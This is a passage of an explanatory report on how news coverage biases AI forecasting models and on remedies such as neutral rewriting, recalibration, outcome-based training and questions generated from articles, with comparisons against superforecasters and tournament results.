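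### Neutral rewriting

A developer could have one model remove loaded language from the articles before another model reads them. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (Kuo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewriting on American crime news but did not measure its effect on forecasts. Using three prompts, GPT-4o mini rewrote paragraphs it had flagged as biased. Human judges and GPT-4o mini itself then rated the rewrites. The table shows the share of paragraphs with no remaining bias under the most thorough prompt.

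| Original paragraph | Human judges | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately biased | 56% | 90% |
| Extremely biased | 45% | 86% |

GPT-4o mini rated its own rewrites much more favorably than people did, so a developer shouldn't rely on the same model to rewrite articles and check them. The most thorough prompt also told the model to paraphrase quotations that contained biased language. That could remove useful evidence, since the exact wording of a president's threat may matter to a forecast.

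The models that Liu tested undid only 4% to 7% of the framing edits overall, and 1% to 4% of those that changed the order or prominence of facts. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference. The models also found slant where there was none. Kimi-K2.6, the best at recognising framing, flagged 75% of the unaltered articles.

Liu's figures are much lower than Kuo and colleagues' partly because the two studies measured different things. Kuo and colleagues asked whether a paragraph still seemed biased, while Liu checked whether the model had undone specific changes. A rewrite that sounds neutral but still puts the most alarming fact first could pass Kuo and colleagues' test and fail Liu's.

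Even perfect rewriting would leave attention bias untouched, because it doesn't change which events the articles cover.

### More varied sources

Adding sources helps if they report different facts, as the Chinese articles seem to have done for ChatGPT 4.1's share-price forecasts. Adding Ukrainian military sources made much less difference to forecasts about the war. Mixing left-leaning and right-leaning American newspapers would do little to correct attention bias in the coverage of causes of death.

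Choosing well-known publishers didn't help much either. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive, the plain Qwen's Brier score was 0.248 instead of 0.250. The larger outlets presumably covered much the same events as the smaller ones.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses a model's past errors to adjust its forecasts after it has made them. It doesn't require knowing what caused the errors. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would make some low forecasts negative, so forecasters usually work with log-odds, log(*f* / (1 − *f*)), where *f* is the forecast. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are zero when *f* is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it.

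Suppose a forecaster gives 0.49 to events that happen 15% of the time. The log-odds are −0.04 for 0.49 and −1.73 for 0.15, so the correction is to subtract 1.69. Applying the same shift to a forecast of 0.80 lowers its log-odds from 1.39 to −0.31, which is a probability of about 0.42. That may be right if the forecaster exaggerates everything, but it makes the forecast worse if the forecaster had strong evidence for 0.80.

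Shifting every forecast by the same amount is a poor remedy for news bias, because the bias affects some kinds of event more than others. In this invented example, half of the questions are about dramatic events and half are about slow ones. The forecasts are too high for the dramatic events and correct for the slow ones, and all forecasts within a type are the same.

| | Share that happened | Original forecast | After one shift |
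|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic events | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Slow events | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| All events | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The shift corrects the overall average, but forecasts for dramatic events are still seven points too high and forecasts for slow events are now seven points too low. If the original forecasts for slow events had been too low, as in the audit example, the overall average might have been about right and the shift would have changed almost nothing.

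The solution is a separate shift for each type of event, but estimating each shift well requires hundreds of resolved questions. This approach also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a shift learned in a quiet year could be wrong during a war, when coverage and the base rate both change.

Alur and colleagues use a different correction in the AIA Forecaster. They multiply the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which pushes forecasts away from 0.5. A forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.30 becomes 0.19. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. When they learned the correction from an older set of questions, the score was 0.110, so corrections don't transfer perfectly between question sets.

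This method, a form of Platt scaling, is designed to fix hedging, and Alur and colleagues found it more reliable than changing the prompt. It can't fix a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5. If alarming news leads a forecaster to give 0.60 to an event whose probability should be 0.15, multiplying the log-odds increases the error. It can also hide alarmism in an average, because most forecasts in a typical test are below 0.5 and the correction lowers all of those.

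### Training on what happened

Developers can also train the model itself on questions with known outcomes. The model makes several forecasts for each question, a scoring rule compares them with the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored best.

The scoring rule determines what the model learns. If an event has a true probability of *q* and the model answers *f*, the expected squared error is

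(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model can improve its expected score only by moving *f* closer to *q*. If dramatic events happen 10% of the time and the model forecasts 22%, the excess worsens its expected score by 0.12², or about 0.014 per question. Training therefore pushes those forecasts down, however alarming the articles were. Unlike a single shift, training can correct forecasts differently for different events, and can teach the model to treat a proposed tariff as weaker evidence than an official decision.

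In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air this way on 1,028 Polymarket events, most with forecasts on several dates. The model itself searched a news archive that held nothing from after the forecast date. They then tested it on later events from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. The Brier scores below, like those in the earlier Forecast-Dojo results, add up the errors for every possible answer. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.680 on FutureX.

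| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| After AlphaBet training | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| After OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 0.583 |

The last row is for a method that uses questions written from news articles.

Ye and colleagues tested what AlphaBet training had changed by saving the articles that the model found before and after training and having several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so over half of the 0.06 advantage may come from better default probabilities rather than better reading. One would expect this if training had corrected a general lean, but the paper doesn't report signed errors for different types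 of event.

On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model still typically assigned the correct answer only about two-thirds as much probability as the market did.

A small detail of the training method can introduce a new bias. One common method compares each forecast's score with the average for its group, then divides by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division changes which forecast training rewards. By their formula, if a model's forecasts for a yes-or-no event are all close to a correct value of 0.10, training pulls them towards about 0.01. In their tests, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, and they leave it out of AlphaBet. Because this overconfidence lowers forecasts for rare events, a developer who looked only at those events could mistake it for a correction of alarmism.

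### Training questions written from the news

Resolved prediction-market questions are scarce, so some developers generate questions from articles. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes how researchers trained OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B. They started with 248,321 articles from five outlets, including CNN and the Hindustan Times. DeepSeek v3 wrote up to three questions per article, and another model removed faulty questions and hints about the answer. That left 52,183 questions, most with a name or place as the answer, such as "Who will become Ukraine's next prime minister?" The researchers added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

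For each open-ended question, the model gives an answer and the probability *p* that it is correct. It scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong, plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer. Without the bonus, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The bonus cut this to about 4%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on *p*, the model still scores best by stating its real confidence.

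On 302 similar test questions from five other outlets, OpenForecaster's probabilities scored better than those of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. But training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

The researchers acknowledge that using only news to write the questions "leads to a distributional bias". Suppose again that 15% of discussed company sales go through. If the press reports 90% of completed sales but only 20% of failed talks, then completed sales make up

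0.15 × 0.9 / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.44

of the reported outcomes. A model trained on yes-or-no questions from those articles would learn that 44% of such sales succeed. It would be perfectly calibrated on its training questions and badly wrong about the world. Open-ended questions avoid this simple version of the problem, but they could still teach a model to favour newsworthy answers. Testing on other outlets wouldn't reveal the error if those outlets also ignored failed talks.

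Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which improved its score on FutureX but worsened it on Forecast-Dojo. The confidence intervals overlap, so the worsening may be due to chance. They suggest that the cause was training on a fixed set of retrieved articles, because the model used its search and other tools 8.3 times per forecast afterwards, down from 12.4. The news-based questions may also have contributed, but the two training methods differ in too many ways to tell.

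A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model the same way, one on questions written from news and one on questions drawn at random from data series. If news-based questions preserve the bias, the first copy should make larger errors in the direction of the coverage. Polymarket questions fall between these two types because they include events that never happened but are mostly about subjects already in the news.

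### How accurate the strongest systems are

The AIA Forecaster combines several of these remedies. It averages ten independent forecasts, replaces that average with the supervising copy's answer only when the copy is highly confident, and then multiplies the log-odds as described above. The scores below are for the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.118 |
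| Average of ten | 0.114 |
| With the supervisor | 0.113 |
| Full system, with corrected log-odds | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 |

The difference between the full system and the superforecasters is not statistically significant. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111.

These results are from 2025, and other systems have since caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi AI's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment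 that becomes less reliable over time.

Tournaments let people and AI forecast the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans came first and second and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The article warns that luck matters a lot with about fifty questions. In late August, with the summer cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who reported this, considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

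### Does this accuracy mean the bias is gone?

The scores do rule out some large biases. The plain Qwen's forecasts with news were 0.34 too high on average, and the square of that error adds 0.12 to its Brier score. That is more than the AIA Forecaster's entire score of 0.108, so the AIA Forecaster can't have had an average bias that large on the questions it answered. Tournaments also score forecasts against real outcomes, so a system can't do well just by sounding sensible or agreeing with the crowd.

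A smaller bias could easily go unnoticed. Forecasts that are five points too high on every question add only 0.0025 to the Brier score, less than the difference between the AIA Forecaster's score and the superforecasters'. If dramatic events make up a tenth of the questions and the forecasts for them are 12 points too high, that adds about 0.0014. A system with that error could still win a tournament, but it would seriously mislead someone who used it to plan for wars or bank failures.

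Human forecasters are also an imperfect standard, because they read the same news. Crowds on forecasting platforms overestimate the chances of military conflict, so an AI forecaster could share that error and still match them. This argument is weaker for superforecasters, who are more accurate than ordinary crowds. If people are as good at discounting unrepresentative news as Pachur's results suggest, matching the best human forecasters would be moderately good evidence against a large attention bias.

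The choice of questions limits the evidence further. Astral Codex Ten's examples from the Metaculus Cup include whether the United States will attack Iran. A system can find plenty of good reporting on that question, and tournaments rarely include questions about dangers that journalists ignore. ForecastBench's dataset questions depend less on news coverage, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on them in July. But a system can answer many of these questions from past data without reading any news, so success on them is weak evidence of how it handles a frightening article.

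The best systems probably don't have the large upward bias of small models, at least on well-covered subjects. A bias of several points on only certain kinds of event remains plausible. The published rankings don't show separate signed errors for dramatic and slow events, but the organisers could calculate them from forecasts they already hold. One season of the Metaculus Cup has far too few questions, since detecting a five-point average error takes about 385 independent questions of each type. In FutureEval, another Metaculus comparison, professional forecasters and the ten best bots had only 99 questions in common in spring 2026. ForecastBench is a better place to start because it has thousands of questions.
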